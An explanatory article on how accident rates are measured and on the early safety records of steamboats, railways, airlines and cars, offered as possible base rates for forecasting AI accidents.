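# Early safety records of new technologies as base rates for AI accidents

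## What an accident rate measures and why people apply old ones to AI

Steamboats, railways, cars and aircraft were mostly more dangerous per use in their first decades than they later became, and enough of the counts survive to trace the decline. These early records might help us estimate how often artificial intelligence (AI) systems will fail, and how badly. But anyone who uses a figure from 1850 or 1960 has to know what it includes, because accident figures depend heavily on definitions. For example, two respected sources give death tolls of 67 and 394 for airline flights in 2025.

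An accident is an unintended event that kills or injures someone or does serious damage. An incident is any recorded failure or near miss, whether or not it caused harm. Safety researchers also separate routine accidents, which are frequent and do limited harm (a worker's injury, a minor collision), from major accidents, which are rare and kill many people or do very large damage.

Exposure is the amount of use during which an accident could have happened. It is usually measured in vehicle-miles travelled for roads, meaning the total distance driven by all vehicles, and in reactor-years for nuclear power, where one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. The accident rate is the number of accidents or deaths divided by exposure. Dividing by exposure accounts for growth in use. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) shows that the number of jet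 accidents fell by about 20% between the decade ending in 2015 and the decade ending in 2025. Departures rose by 22%, so the rate per departure fell by 35%.

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a group of comparable past cases, and forecasters use it as a starting estimate for a new case. The group is called the reference class, and choosing it is often the hard part. For example, a forecaster might want to estimate the chance that a new jet model will suffer a hull loss, an accident that destroys the plane or damages it beyond repair. By Boeing's figures, all jets since 1959 had 1.05 hull losses per million departures, while models no longer in service, mostly early ones such as the 707 and the Comet 4, had 5.65. Both are defensible reference classes for a new jet, but the second rate is more than five times the first. The choice is much wider for AI, because a forecaster could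 start from office software, cars or nuclear reactors.

A safety learning curve is the fall of an accident rate as time passes or experience accumulates. The simplest version assumes that the rate falls by the same percentage every year:

r(t) = r₀·e^(−kt)

Here r₀ is the rate at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k is the speed of the decline. The rate halves every ln 2/k years, or about 0.69/k. According to MIT News, airline flying has become roughly twice as safe in each decade since the late 1960s. That is a halving time of ten years, so k is about 0.07 and the rate falls by nearly 7% a year. In another version, the rate depends on experience instead of time. It is proportional to N^(−b), where N is cumulative exposure and b is the learning exponent, so each doubling of N multiplies the rate by 2^(−b).

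### Per mile, per hour or per flight

Both formulas need a rate, and a rate needs a choice of exposure. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Table 2-9* sets the accidents of US airlines against three different measures. The airlines had 51 accidents in 1999 and 30 in 2009. How fast they improved depends on the denominator:

| Accidents per | 1999 | 2009 | Fall | Halving time from these two years |
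|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million aircraft-miles | 0.718 | 0.397 | 45% | 11.7 years |
| 100,000 flight hours | 0.291 | 0.167 | 43% | 12.5 years |
| 100,000 departures | 0.451 | 0.290 | 36% | 15.7 years |

The gap arises because flights got longer. The average one covered about 628 miles in 1999 and 730 in 2009, so total miles rose while departures fell. (Halving times from two single years are rough in any case. The rate per departure nearly halved between 2003 and 2004 alone.)

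The best denominator for an accident rate is the one that correlates most strongly with accidents. Boeing estimates that takeoff, initial climb, final approach and landing take up 6% of a 1.5-hour flight, but they accounted for 70% of fatal accidents from 2016 to 2025. Cruising takes up 57% of the time and accounted for 10%. A flight twice as long still has one takeoff and one landing, so its risk is far less than double. Boeing calculates its rates per departure because, it says, accidents correlate more strongly with departures than with flight hours, passenger-miles or the number of planes in service. A rate per mile improves whenever airlines lengthen their routes, even if takeoffs and landings are no safer.

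The risk of driving, by contrast, grows with distance, and this was part of a long dispute over whether flying is safer than driving. Evans and colleagues had concluded that a low-risk driver on rural interstate highways was safer in the car than in the air on trips under 602 miles. *Nonstop Flying Is Safer Than Driving* (Sivak, Weintraub and Flannagan, 1991) re-estimated the risk of flying by the number of nonstop segments in the trip and found flying safer. *Flying and Driving after the September 11 Attacks* (American Scientist, 2003) updated the comparison. On the major US airlines from 1992 to 2001, a passenger's chance of dying was 78.6 in a billion per nonstop flight, including the hijacked flights of September 11. A driver's chance of dying on a rural interstate was 4.4 in a billion per kilometre. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a break-even distance of 18 kilometres,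 or 36 if the air trip has one stop. The data had also changed since the earlier studies, so the change of denominator does not explain all of the drop from 602 miles to 18 kilometres.

A rate per kilometre makes short flights look more dangerous than long ones, even though the risk per flight is much the same. From the same figures, a risk of 78.6 in a billion per flight works out to about 0.07 in a billion per kilometre over the average flight of 1,157 kilometres. Over a flight of 300 kilometres it works out to 0.26 in a billion per kilometre, nearly four times as much.

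Passengers may care about their own chance of dying, which is slightly different from the number of crashes. In *Airline Safety*, the MIT management scientist Arnold Barnett (2019) called deaths per 100 million passenger-miles "a troubled statistic". He prefers deaths per boarding because it "literally reflects the fraction of passengers who perished during air journeys" (quoted in Insurance Journal, *Commercial Air Travel Passenger Death Rate Continues to Decline*, 2020). A rate of fatal accidents per departure counts an accident that kills one of 200 passengers the same as one that kills all 200, while deaths per boarding gives the second 200 times the weight.

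### One year, four counts

The numerator is as much of a problem as the denominator. Four organisations publish worldwide accident counts for 2025: Boeing, the airline trade association IATA, the UN civil aviation agency ICAO, and the nonprofit Flight Safety Foundation (*2025 Safety Report*, 2026).

| Source | Aircraft and flights covered | Accidents | Fatal accidents | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
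| Boeing | Commercial jets above 27,216 kg, except Soviet, post-Soviet and Chinese makes | 36 | 3 | 67 on board |
| IATA | Commercial jets and turboprops of 5,700 kg or more, passenger and cargo | 51 | 8 | 394 on board |
| ICAO | Scheduled commercial flights by airplanes over 5,700 kg | 85 | 4 | 387, some of them on the ground |
| Flight Safety Foundation | Airliner models with a certificate for more than 14 passengers | 101 | 12 | 420 on board |

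Most of the gap between Boeing's 67 deaths and IATA's 394 comes from one crash. On June 12, 2025, Air India Flight 171 crashed just after takeoff from Ahmedabad, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. When Boeing published its summary in April 2026, the international group that sorts accidents by type still listed the crash as "unknown or undetermined", and Boeing leaves such events out until the official investigation settles the matter. IATA had no firm classification either, but it put the crash in a residual category, "other end state", and counted the 241 deaths on board. The remaining 86 deaths were all on turboprops, which Boeing does not cover.

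The same rule also kept out the 2016 crash of an Airbus, EgyptAir Flight 804, which may ease a reader's suspicion about Boeing omitting the crash of its own 787 at Ahmedabad. Boeing added Flight 804 only recently, after the classifying group moved it from "unknown" to fire. Boeing's figure for 2025 will probably rise in the same way. The newest year in an accident series can therefore be the least settled.

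ICAO and IATA also report different accident rates, with ICAO's at 2.2 per million departures and IATA's at 1.32 per million flights. They count nearly the same number of flights, 38 million and 38.7 million, so the difference must come from how they define an accident. ICAO counts any event in which someone on board is seriously injured, which includes most broken bones and any injury needing more than 48 hours in hospital. It also counts damage that weakens the aircraft's structure, performance or handling and would normally need major repair. IATA requires a death, the loss of the aircraft, or major structural damage costing more than $1 million or 10% of the hull's insured value, whichever is lower. If a flight attendant breaks an ankle in turbulence, ICAO therefore counts an accident but IATA does not. Flight Safety Foundation, which uses the ICAO definition, attributed 26 of the 101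 accidents it counted to turbulence.

These choices can change the direction of a trend as well as its level. Between 2024 and 2025, fatal accidents fell from 10 to 4 on ICAO's count and from 15 to 12 on Flight Safety Foundation's, but rose from 7 to 8 on IATA's. Deaths rose on all three counts because of a heavy tail, a distribution in which a few very large events account for much of the total harm. This also makes a single year's death toll a poor guide to a trend. Air India 171 accounted for 260 of the 387 deaths in ICAO's 2025 count. AeroSafety World's *Mixed Results* (2026) notes that the 260 include 19 people on the ground.

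An organisation can also change its own definition of an accident. IATA's *Safety Report* (2025) gave 46 accidents for 2024, a rate of 1.13 per million flights. A year later, after changes to the definition and the data, IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) gave 54 accidents and a rate of 1.42 for the same year. The accident rate fell 7% from 2024 to 2025 on the revised series, but comparing the 2025 rate with the original 2024 rate would show a 17% rise. IATA also notes that it has not adjusted the $1 million damage threshold for inflation since 2005, so milder damage has gradually come to count as an accident, which hides part of the improvement in safety.

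The organisations know about the problem. *Harmonised Accident-Rate Reporting* describes a 2010 agreement between ICAO, IATA, the European Commission and the US Department of Transportation to exchange safety information. One result was a joint ICAO and IATA rate of 2.4 accidents per million flights for 2012, according to International Airport Review's *Civil and commercial aviation harmonized accident rate drops by 33 per cent*. The two bodies still gave separate headline figures for 2025.

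### Why the earliest years are the hardest to read

All this concerns an industry with common definitions and a treaty that obliges states to investigate accidents. A new technology usually has neither. Until a law or agency requires reports, the only record of a minor accident may be a repair bill, and people have little reason to log every trip.

Even the American airline table lacks some data for the years when the accident rate fell most steeply. It has no departures before 1980, no flight hours for 1960, and no serious injuries for 1960 or 1965. Accidents per aircraft-mile dropped by 81% between 1960 and 1975, and the flight hours only partly show how much of that drop came from safer flying. From 1965 to 1975, the rate per mile fell by 72% and the rate per hour by 63%. The rate per mile fell further because average speed rose from about 327 to 442 miles an hour, so planes covered more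 ground in each hour. The rate per departure, which suits flying best, can't be calculated from the table for these years. Later figures are also affected by a rule change in March 1997 that brought smaller commuter planes into the series, and the Bureau of Transportation Statistics warns that figures from before and after the change are hard to compare.

Missing accidents and missing exposure bias a learning curve in opposite directions. Let c(t) be the share of accidents that are recorded. The recorded rate is then c(t)·r(t), and if c grows by a steady percentage g each year, the recorded rate declines at speed k − g instead of k. If a technology's true accident rate halves in ten years while reporting improves from half of all accidents to all of them, the recorded rate does not change. Early under-reporting therefore makes a technology look safer at the start than it was and makes its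 improvement look slower. If g exceeds k, a real decline appears as a rise. Unlogged early trips have the reverse effect, making the early rate look too high and later progress too fast.

Under-reporting is probably the more common problem for routine accidents, but it affects major accidents much less, since a disaster that kills a hundred people is hard to overlook even where no agency exists. Death rates are therefore safer to compare across a century than injury or incident rates. Information about the causes of accidents is also incomplete, even today. IATA found published final reports for only 63% of aviation accidents from 2019 to 2023, with regional figures ranging from 81% in the Commonwealth of Independent States to 19% in Africa. AI has a more basic gap, since public data on exposure are mostly missing.

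People on both sides of the argument about AI risk still use the safety records of older technologies. Some expect AI to follow the historical pattern of frequent failures early on and long improvement afterwards. Others reply that accident rates took decades to fall, and that AI systems are spreading too fast and too widely to allow that much time for learning.

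## Steamboat boilers and railways in the nineteenth century

American steamboats have one of the oldest accident records from which historians can calculate a rate per unit of use. Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat on the Hudson in 1807, and the first deadly boiler explosion occurred in June 1816, aboard the *Washington* near Marietta, Ohio. Over the next three decades, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, 185 steamboats exploded on the western rivers (the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries) and 45 in the rest of the country.

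The death toll is less certain. The historian Louis Hunter put it at about 3,270 between 1816 and 1848. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, gives two lower counts, 2,563 by the steamboat captain Thomas Haldeman and 2,221 by the economist David Denault, who re-examined the records in 1993. Death counts for single disasters vary as much. The *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis in 1830, and Blanchard, in *1830 — Feb 24, steamboat Helen McGregor boiler explosion*, found tolls from 33 to 60 and could not discredit any of them.

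In March 1840 the Senate Committee on Commerce listed 272 American steamboat accidents with 1,921 deaths. Boilers accounted for 103 of the accidents and 886 of the deaths, fewer than half of each. Most of the other deaths came from fires, collisions and shipwrecks.

### Why the boilers burst

Fulton and his partners took their Hudson River designs west, where the boats "fared poorly in the shallow, turbulent waters of the Mississippi" (*High-Pressure, Part I*, 2022). Their low-pressure engines needed a condenser, which cools the used steam back into water and so creates a partial vacuum behind the piston. A high-pressure engine pushes the piston with high-pressure steam and then releases the steam. It burned more fuel, but it was light, cheap and powerful, and on the western rivers wood was plentiful while capital and skill were scarce.

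The boiler was a long iron cylinder, mostly full of water, with walls about a quarter of an inch thick. Metal tubes called flues carried hot gases from the fire through the water, and the water kept the metal cool. If the water fell below the top of a flue, the bare iron overheated and weakened until ordinary steam pressure could crush it. On a western steamboat the water normally stood only about one inch above the flues. Bernhardt gives six or seven inches for low-pressure boilers and about 14 for locomotives.

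Steamboat boilers were most dangerous when the boat stopped at a landing. The crew kept the fire going to save time, but the pump that fed the boilers ran off the main shaft and stopped with the boat. Passengers crowding to one side added to the danger by tilting the boat, which made water run through the connecting pipes from the higher boilers to the lower ones and left the higher flues dry. Of 23 British explosions in the Senate committee's report, 19 happened while the vessel was stopping or just as the engine started.

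Engineers had no good way to see the water level. They opened small taps, called gauge cocks, at different heights and looked at what came out. Foaming could make the reading wrong by four to six inches, the committee wrote, when the margin was one inch. At high pressure, hot water also flashes into steam as it leaves the tap, so it takes experience to tell the two apart, according to a contributor to the mariners' forum thread *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*.

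Crews also ran the boilers hard, usually at 175 to 200 pounds per square inch on the rivers in the early 1850s. Engineers habitually disabled the safety valve, which is supposed to open when pressure gets too high. They did this partly out of recklessness and partly because a boat that lost power in a swift current could hit rocks or another boat. John Burke's "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" (1966), the standard history, blames the explosions partly on builders ignoring the design rules of Oliver Evans, a pioneer of the high-pressure engine. Bernhardt disputes this because Evans himself had recommended some of the dangerous practices.

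Nobody could settle the matter because nobody knew why boilers exploded. Some engineers thought that water broke down into hydrogen and oxygen inside the boiler and that the hydrogen ignited. Others suspected electricity. A popular "flash" theory held that water meeting overheated steam or metal turned into steam so quickly that no valve could release it. (The software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson later drew a comparison between high-pressure steam engines and computer software.)

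### The Franklin Institute's experiments

The Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, began investigating boiler explosions in 1830. Congress had asked Treasury Secretary Samuel Ingham to investigate them after the *Helen McGregor* disaster, and he offered the institute money. The physicist Alexander Dallas Bache drew up a list of experiments costing about $1,500. *Invention & Technology* calls the funding the first federal money for private research.

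One group of investigators built two small boilers. The first was a glass cylinder 14 inches long with brass ends, so that they could watch the water and compare its true level with the gauge. The second was iron, three feet long, and sat in a brick furnace. They tested the rival theories one at a time:

- Water did not decompose into hydrogen and oxygen in the boiler.
- Injecting water into very hot steam lowered the pressure, and more water lowered it further. The flash theory had predicted the opposite.
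- A sudden jump in pressure was unnecessary. In a quarry outside the city, the investigators raised the pressure in test boilers slowly until they burst, and the explosions were just as violent.
- Gauge cocks gave false water levels. A glass tube was much more reliable if the crew kept it clear of sediment.

They also tested the alloy plugs that French law required in boilers. These were supposed to melt at a set temperature and let the steam out. But steam pressure squeezed some of the metals out of the alloy, which changed its melting point. To prevent this, Bache enclosed the alloy in a tube that exposed it to the heat but not the pressure.

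Walter Johnson, a chemist, led a second group that measured the strength of boiler metals when hot. He also found that nine pounds of red-hot iron put into water produced about one pound of steam. So the flash theory was wrong about hot steam but partly right about hot metal, and water returning to a bare flue was a real hazard.

The institute reported on explosions in 1836 and on materials in 1837. It recommended inspections, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties. But the findings reached few of the people who ran boilers. According to Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, the separate printing was only 500 copies. In 1840 the Senate committee still attributed explosions to spray that turned "instantly" into steam when it met overheated steam. In 1849 the government issued 10,000 copies of a report with long extracts from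 the study, and Langlois and colleagues date wider understanding from then.

### The acts of 1838 and 1852

Congress passed a law requiring steamboat boiler inspections in 1838, after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati that April. The Senate committee put the deaths at 120 and Langlois and colleagues put them at 151, while Invention & Technology's figures for passengers and survivors imply more than 180. The law required an inspection every six months but did not say what the inspector should check. Boat owners paid him $5 per inspection, his only income from the job. The Senate committee found that some inspectors issued certificates without going on board, and the law had no penalty for this. Under the law, an explosion also counted as evidence of negligence in court, but few victims sued, partly because owners often had no money to pay.

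The 1852 act set up a federal inspection service under nine supervising inspectors, and the government paid for the inspections. Each year an inspector had to fill the boiler with water and pump it to one and a half times its working pressure. This hydrostatic test finds weak metal fairly safely, because cold water under pressure stores far less energy than steam. Engineers and pilots needed licences. Boilers needed stamped iron plate, an adequate water supply and a safety valve in a locked case, and tampering with a valve could bring 18 months in prison, according to The Waterways Journal's *Subchapter M is the latest in a series of marine regulatory systems* (2018).

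The law exempted ferries, tugs, towboats and steamers under 150 tons, as Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* noted at the time. The maximum working pressure was 110 pounds per square inch according to Langlois and colleagues and 150 according to Bernhardt, who adds that inspectors were satisfied if they could hold crews to 170. The Treasury also equipped hundreds of boats with a patented alarm that used a melting alloy. It apparently worked badly, engineers hated it, and it was gone by the early 1860s.

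Denault's data allow a comparison of rates before and after each law. He combined corrected lists of explosions on the western rivers with estimates of person-miles, meaning the miles travelled by all passengers and crew. Langlois and colleagues print the yearly rates, and multiplying them by the traffic gives back the counts:

| Years | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
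|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 17 | 88 | 38 | 196 |
| 1831–38 | 63 | 735 | 21 | 246 |
| 1839–52 | 151 | 1,557 | 9.0 | 92 |
| 1853–60 | 47 | 578 | 2.3 | 28 |

The year 1830 is missing because its printed traffic figures are identical to those for 1828, which must be an error. It also has the highest printed rate, 1,151 deaths per billion person-miles. The death rates cover only boiler explosions, and their levels are rough because the traffic figures are later estimates.

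The explosion rate was already falling before the 1838 act. It halved about every nine years between the midpoints of the first two periods, and it kept falling at the same pace after the act. Langlois and colleagues tested for an effect of that act and found no significant one. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a Harvard law student's paper, credits the two acts together with a dramatic fall in explosions and deaths. Both acts do look good in a simple before-and-after comparison, but that comparison doesn't account for the earlier decline.

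After the 1852 act, by contrast, the halving time shortened to five or six years. In the economists' regression, which controls for the time trend, the age of the fleet and crowding, explosions per person-mile were about 65% lower after the act than they would otherwise have been. When they placed the break in 1848 or 1850 instead, they found no significant effect, and 1854 and 1856 gave weaker results than 1852.

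This is decent evidence that the act worked, though the size of the effect depends on the model. If the rate had kept halving every nine years, it would have been about 3.8 explosions per billion person-miles for 1853–60, and the actual rate was only 40% lower. Just before 1852, many boats had also adopted glass water gauges, wrought-iron boiler heads and the "doctor", a separate pump that kept feeding the boilers while the boat stood at a landing. The economists' projection without the law falls from 9.5 in 1853 to 3.7 in 1860, while the actual rate was 2.2 in both years. On those figures, the act mostly brought forward an improvement that was coming anyway.

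Burke described an unregulated system that failed until government stepped in. Langlois and colleagues dispute this, and they seem to be right about explosions per mile. The death rate fits their argument less well. It was higher in 1831–38 than in 1825–29 because boats had grown and carried more people, so the average explosion killed about 12 people instead of five.

The worst explosion came in April 1865, 13 years after the 1852 act, when the boilers of the *Sultana* blew up above Memphis. The boat had left Vicksburg with a hastily patched boiler and more than 2,000 people on board, most of them Union soldiers released from Confederate prisons. Its legal capacity was 376. Estimates of the dead run from about 1,100 to 1,800. Even the lowest is nearly twice the number killed by all the western explosions of 1853–60, so any average that stops in 1860 leaves out a large part of the harm. Army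 officers and the boat's captain, who wanted the fares, had overridden the inspection system's limits. Congress added to the law the next year with *An Act further to provide for the Safety of the Lives* of steamboat passengers.

### Railway passengers: signals and brakes

Railways developed at the same time as the western steamboats and had their own early hazards. Some of the first American lines saved money by fastening thin iron straps to wooden rails. *Death Rode the Rails, Indeed* (2020), a review of Mark Aldrich's history of American railway accidents, explains that these straps could come loose and thrust up through the carriage floor, though these "snakeheads" killed relatively few people. A more lasting problem was that trains cannot steer and need a long distance to stop.

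At first, railways kept trains apart by time. A signalman let each train go a fixed number of minutes after the last one, which was safe only if the earlier train kept moving. Block signalling keeps trains apart by distance. It divides the line into sections with a signalman at each end. Before letting a train in, the first signalman asks the second by telegraph whether the section is clear. The second accepts the train, watches it arrive, and looks for the lamp on its last carriage to make sure that no part has been left behind. He reports the section clear only after this check, and the signal stays at danger until he does.

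Brakes improved in two steps. On early trains, the driver whistled for guards to screw down hand brakes on a few vehicles. Continuous brakes let the driver brake every carriage through a pipe running the length of the train. In the simple version, he applied the brakes by creating a vacuum in the pipe, so they came off if the pipe parted. In the automatic version, a vacuum or compressed air in the pipe held the brakes off, so any break in the pipe applied them.

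On June 12, 1889, a crowded Sunday-school excursion train stalled on a steep hill near Armagh in Ireland, and the crew decided to take the front part on first. The train had the simple vacuum brake, so uncoupling the carriages released the brakes on the rear part. A hand brake and some stones under the wheels held it until the front part rolled back slightly and nudged it. The rear carriages then ran down the hill into the next train, which had set off after the usual time interval. About 80 people died, many of them children. Automatic brakes would have held the carriages, and block signalling would have kept the second train out of that section of track.

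Both remedies had been available for years, and many British companies already used them. Parliament passed the Regulation of Railways Act within three months. The Act gave the government power to require block signalling, automatic continuous brakes on passenger trains, and interlocking, a mechanism that stops a signalman from setting signals and points that conflict.

### Railway workers: couplers and a slower decline

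In the United States, most of the danger fell on workers. Langlois and colleagues note that employee deaths outnumbered passenger deaths by ten to one in 1900. Most of these workers died in routine accidents that killed one person at a time and drew much less attention than a wreck. Brakemen had one of the most dangerous jobs. They ran along the roofs of moving freight cars to turn the hand brakes and stood between cars to join them.

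The old railway coupler was an iron link held by a pin at each end. As one car rolled towards another, the brakeman guided the link into its socket by hand and dropped the pin. If he was slow, the cars could crush his fingers or his body. An automatic coupler has a hook on each car, and the hooks swing shut and lock on contact. A lever at the side of the car releases them, so nobody has to stand between the cars to couple or uncouple them.

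The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 required automatic couplers on cars in interstate traffic and enough power-braked cars for the driver to control the train without brakemen on the roofs. Congress gave the railways until 1898 to comply, and extensions moved the deadline to 1900. Casualties from coupling fell by roughly three quarters within a decade of the act. Employees' overall risk of dying at work fell only slightly, from about one in 357 in the year to June 1889 to about one in 400 in 1900, because workers still fell from trains, got run over in yards and died in wrecks.

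Meanwhile traffic grew, and the total toll grew with it. In 1907 American railways killed nearly 12,000 passengers, workers and others, more than any other cause of violent death, according to the publisher's summary of Aldrich (2010), in *Death Rode the Rails*. (A Stanford University history page turns this into an annual average since the industry began, which is far too high.)

Passengers faced a much smaller risk. Chest of Books' *Accidents* gives one death per 49.7 million passenger-miles, or about 20 per billion, for a year that seems to be in the early 1900s. Langlois and colleagues give 57 per billion for 1900, nearly three times as much, and ordinary year-to-year variation can't explain so large a gap. On either figure, passengers on American trains around 1900 faced about the same risk per mile as passengers on western steamboats in the 1850s had faced from boiler explosions alone.

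The risk to railway workers eventually fell a long way. Drudi (2007) gives 8.0 deaths per 100,000 people employed in American railways for 1998–2002, against about 280 in 1889. If the two figures are comparable, the rate halved about every 22 years, much more slowly than the rate of steamboat explosions. The risk to passengers fell even further. The early figure of 20 per billion corresponds to about 440 passenger deaths in a year, while the National Safety Council's *Railroad Deaths and Injuries* lists two in 2024, a far larger drop than lower passenger traffic could explain. Eight employees died on duty that year. Railway deaths still totalled 954, because most of those killed on American railways are now trespassers or people at level crossings, whom better brakes and signals do little to protect.

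## Cars: a falling death rate and a rising death toll

Cars became far safer per mile during the twentieth century, but the number of people they killed rose in almost every decade until the 1970s. In the United States, annual deaths rose from 26 in 1899, the first year on record, to a peak of 54,589 in 1972. By then, the death rate per mile driven was less than a fifth of what it had been in 1921.

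The deaths and mileage in the table come from the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026) and, for 2025, from *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The last column divides the deaths by the US population.

| Year | Deaths | VMT (billions) | Deaths per 100 million VMT | Deaths per 100,000 people |
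|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 36 | 0.1 | 36.00 | 0.05 |
| 1910 | 1,599 | 3.6 | 44.66 | 1.7 |
| 1920 | 12,155 | 47.6 | 25.54 | 11.4 |
| 1930 | 31,204 | 206 | 15.12 | 25.4 |
| 1940 | 32,914 | 302 | 10.89 | 24.9 |
| 1950 | 33,186 | 458 | 7.24 | 21.8 |
| 1960 | 36,399 | 719 | 5.06 | 20.1 |
| 1970 | 53,816 | 1,110 | 4.85 | 26.2 |
| 1980 | 51,091 | 1,527 | 3.35 | 22.5 |
| 1990 | 44,599 | 2,144 | 2.08 | 17.9 |
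| 2000 | 41,945 | 2,747 | 1.53 | 14.9 |
| 2010 | 32,999 | 2,967 | 1.11 | 10.7 |
| 2020 | 39,007 | 2,904 | 1.34 | 11.8 |
| 2025 (estimate) | 36,640 | 3,324 | 1.10 | 10.7 |

The newest estimate, in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, is 16,750 deaths in the first half of 2026, or 1.02 per 100 million vehicle miles traveled. The rate is usually higher in the second half of the year, so this figure is not comparable with a full-year rate. In 2025, the rate was 1.05 in each of the first two quarters and 1.15 in each of the last two.

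Definitions matter less for cars than for airlines. The Federal Highway Administration gives 55,600 deaths for 1972, about 2% more than the usual figure, because its older counts include people who died more than 30 days after the crash. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics adjusts the older counts to the 30-day limit. The National Safety Council's *Preliminary Semiannual Estimates* put the toll for the first half of 2026 at 18,460, about 10% above NHTSA's, because the Council also counts later deaths and deaths in places such as driveways and car parks, according to its *Comparison of NSC and NHTSA Estimates*.

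### The first two decades

The mileage figures before 1921 are doubtful. The detailed distance tables in *Historical Statistics of the United States Millennial Edition Online* start in 1921, and the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* dates the first estimate of miles driven to 1923. The Federal Highway Administration prints mileage back to 1900, but those figures imply that the average vehicle covered 13,973 miles in 1903 and only 5,152 in 1920, according to the US Census Bureau's *Transportation Indicators for Motor Vehicles and Airlines* (2003). The 1903 average is higher than that of any later year up to 2001, which is hard to believe given the cars and roads of 1903.

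The table may have too few vehicles, because many states did not yet register cars, or it may have too many miles. If the cars registered in 1903 had averaged the same distance as cars in 1920, the 1903 death rate would have been about 69 per 100 million VMT instead of the printed 25.

The printed rate also nearly doubles between 1904 and 1909, from 22.9 to 45.3, but deaths per vehicle rose by only 21% over those five years. The rest of the increase comes from the supposed fall in miles per vehicle, so that part of the increase may not have happened.

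Deaths per vehicle and deaths per person moved in opposite directions between 1900 and 1920. Deaths per 100,000 vehicles fell from 450 to 132, a drop of 71%. Deaths per 100,000 people rose more than 200-fold, because almost nobody had a car in 1900. The per-vehicle figure comes closer to measuring how dangerous cars were, but it would also fall if people drove each car less. It seems safest to start the learning curve in 1921, although this leaves out the car's first two decades of wide use.

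### How fast the rate fell

From 1921 to 1966, the death rate fell from 24.08 to 5.50 per 100 million vehicle miles traveled. In the exponential formula, k is ln(24.08/5.50)/45, or about 0.033, which is a fall of 3.2% a year. From 1966 to 2025, the rate fell from 5.50 to 1.10, or 2.7% a year. People often split the series at 1966 because a law Congress passed that year led to federal safety standards for cars. The economist Sam Peltzman later disputed that the standards saved lives.

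The comparison is fragile, because it depends on which years one picks:

| Period | Fall per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 1921–1961 | 3.9% | 17 years |
| 1921–1966 | 3.2% | 21 years |
| 1961–2025 | 2.3% | 30 years |
| 1966–2014 | 3.3% | 20 years |
| 1966–2025 | 2.7% | 25 years |

Splitting the death-rate series at 1961 makes progress look much faster before the split than after it, but splitting it at 1966 and stopping in 2014 makes the two periods look about the same. The rate was 12% higher in 1966 than in 1961. One likely reason is that the first children of the postwar baby boom turned 16 in 1962, and young drivers crash more than older ones.

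By the estimate for 2025, the death rate has not improved since 2014, when it was 1.08 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, the lowest full-year rate on record. In 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, driving fell by 11% but deaths rose by 7%. The rate jumped from 1.08 in the first quarter to 1.43 in the second, perhaps because emptier roads let people drive faster. For all of 2021 it was 1.38, about the same as in 2007. NHTSA then counted 15 quarterly declines in deaths in a row, from the spring of 2022 to the end of 2025.

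The death rate fits a steady exponential decline only roughly. It fell by 4% between 1960 and 1970 but by 38% between 1980 and 1990, and it was higher in 2020 than in 2010.

### What made driving safer

Deaths per mile depend on how often people crash and how often crashes are fatal. Better roads mostly reduce the number of crashes. On an Interstate highway, a barrier or a wide strip of land separates opposing traffic, ramps replace crossings, and pedestrians and cyclists are mostly absent. Rural Interstates had 1.20 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles traveled in 1995, half the 2.40 on other main rural roads, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Injuries* (1996).

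This also means the national rate can fall without any single road or car getting safer. If a driver switches from an ordinary main road to a new Interstate, the risk of that trip roughly halves. The mix of drivers also affects the rate, and the baby boom probably raised it for a while by adding many beginners.

Vehicle design mostly affects whether people survive a crash. Someone who stops from speed v over a distance d decelerates at an average of v²/2d, so a longer stopping distance means less force on the body. If a car hits a wall at 30 miles an hour and its front end crumples by 60 centimetres, a belted driver slows down with the car, at roughly 15 times the acceleration of gravity. An unbelted driver keeps moving until the steering wheel or windscreen stops them, perhaps within 10 centimetres, at about 90 times gravity. An airbag adds some stopping distance and spreads the force over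 a larger area.

In Science Norway's *How did the USA go from being a pioneer in road safety*, Rune Elvik of Norway's Institute of Transport Economics credits America's early network of safe highways and its requirements for seat belts, airbags and crumple zones. He also thinks the national speed limit of 55 miles an hour, in force from 1974 to 1987, contributed to a sharp drop in deaths. Deaths fell by 16% in 1974 while driving fell by less than 3%, but fuel was also scarce and expensive that winter, which may have changed how people drove.

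Drink-driving laws and emergency medicine helped too. American states raised the drinking age to 21 in the 1980s and later lowered the legal limit for blood alcohol. *Fatality Facts 2024*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), still lists alcohol as a contributor to that year's deaths, along with speeding and unworn seat belts. Ambulances and trauma surgery save people after a crash. More recently, some patients have received blood transfusions before reaching hospital, which NHTSA says cuts deaths among those with severe bleeding by 37%. Better medicine lowers the death rate without changing the accident rate, so the fall in the death rate overstates how much better people became at avoiding crashes.

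It is hard to say how much each of these changes contributed, since they overlapped for decades.

### Countries that improved faster

Elvik considers the United States an early leader in road safety, but several rich countries now do much better. The International Transport Forum's *Road Safety Annual Report 2025* gives 1.9 deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres in Norway and 2.6 in Sweden in 2024, and 7.8 in the United States in 2023. Norway's rate is about 0.31 per 100 million miles, less than a third of the lowest American rate on record. Great Britain had 4.7 deaths per billion vehicle-miles in 2024, according to the RAC Foundation's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report* (2025), against 11.9 in the United States.

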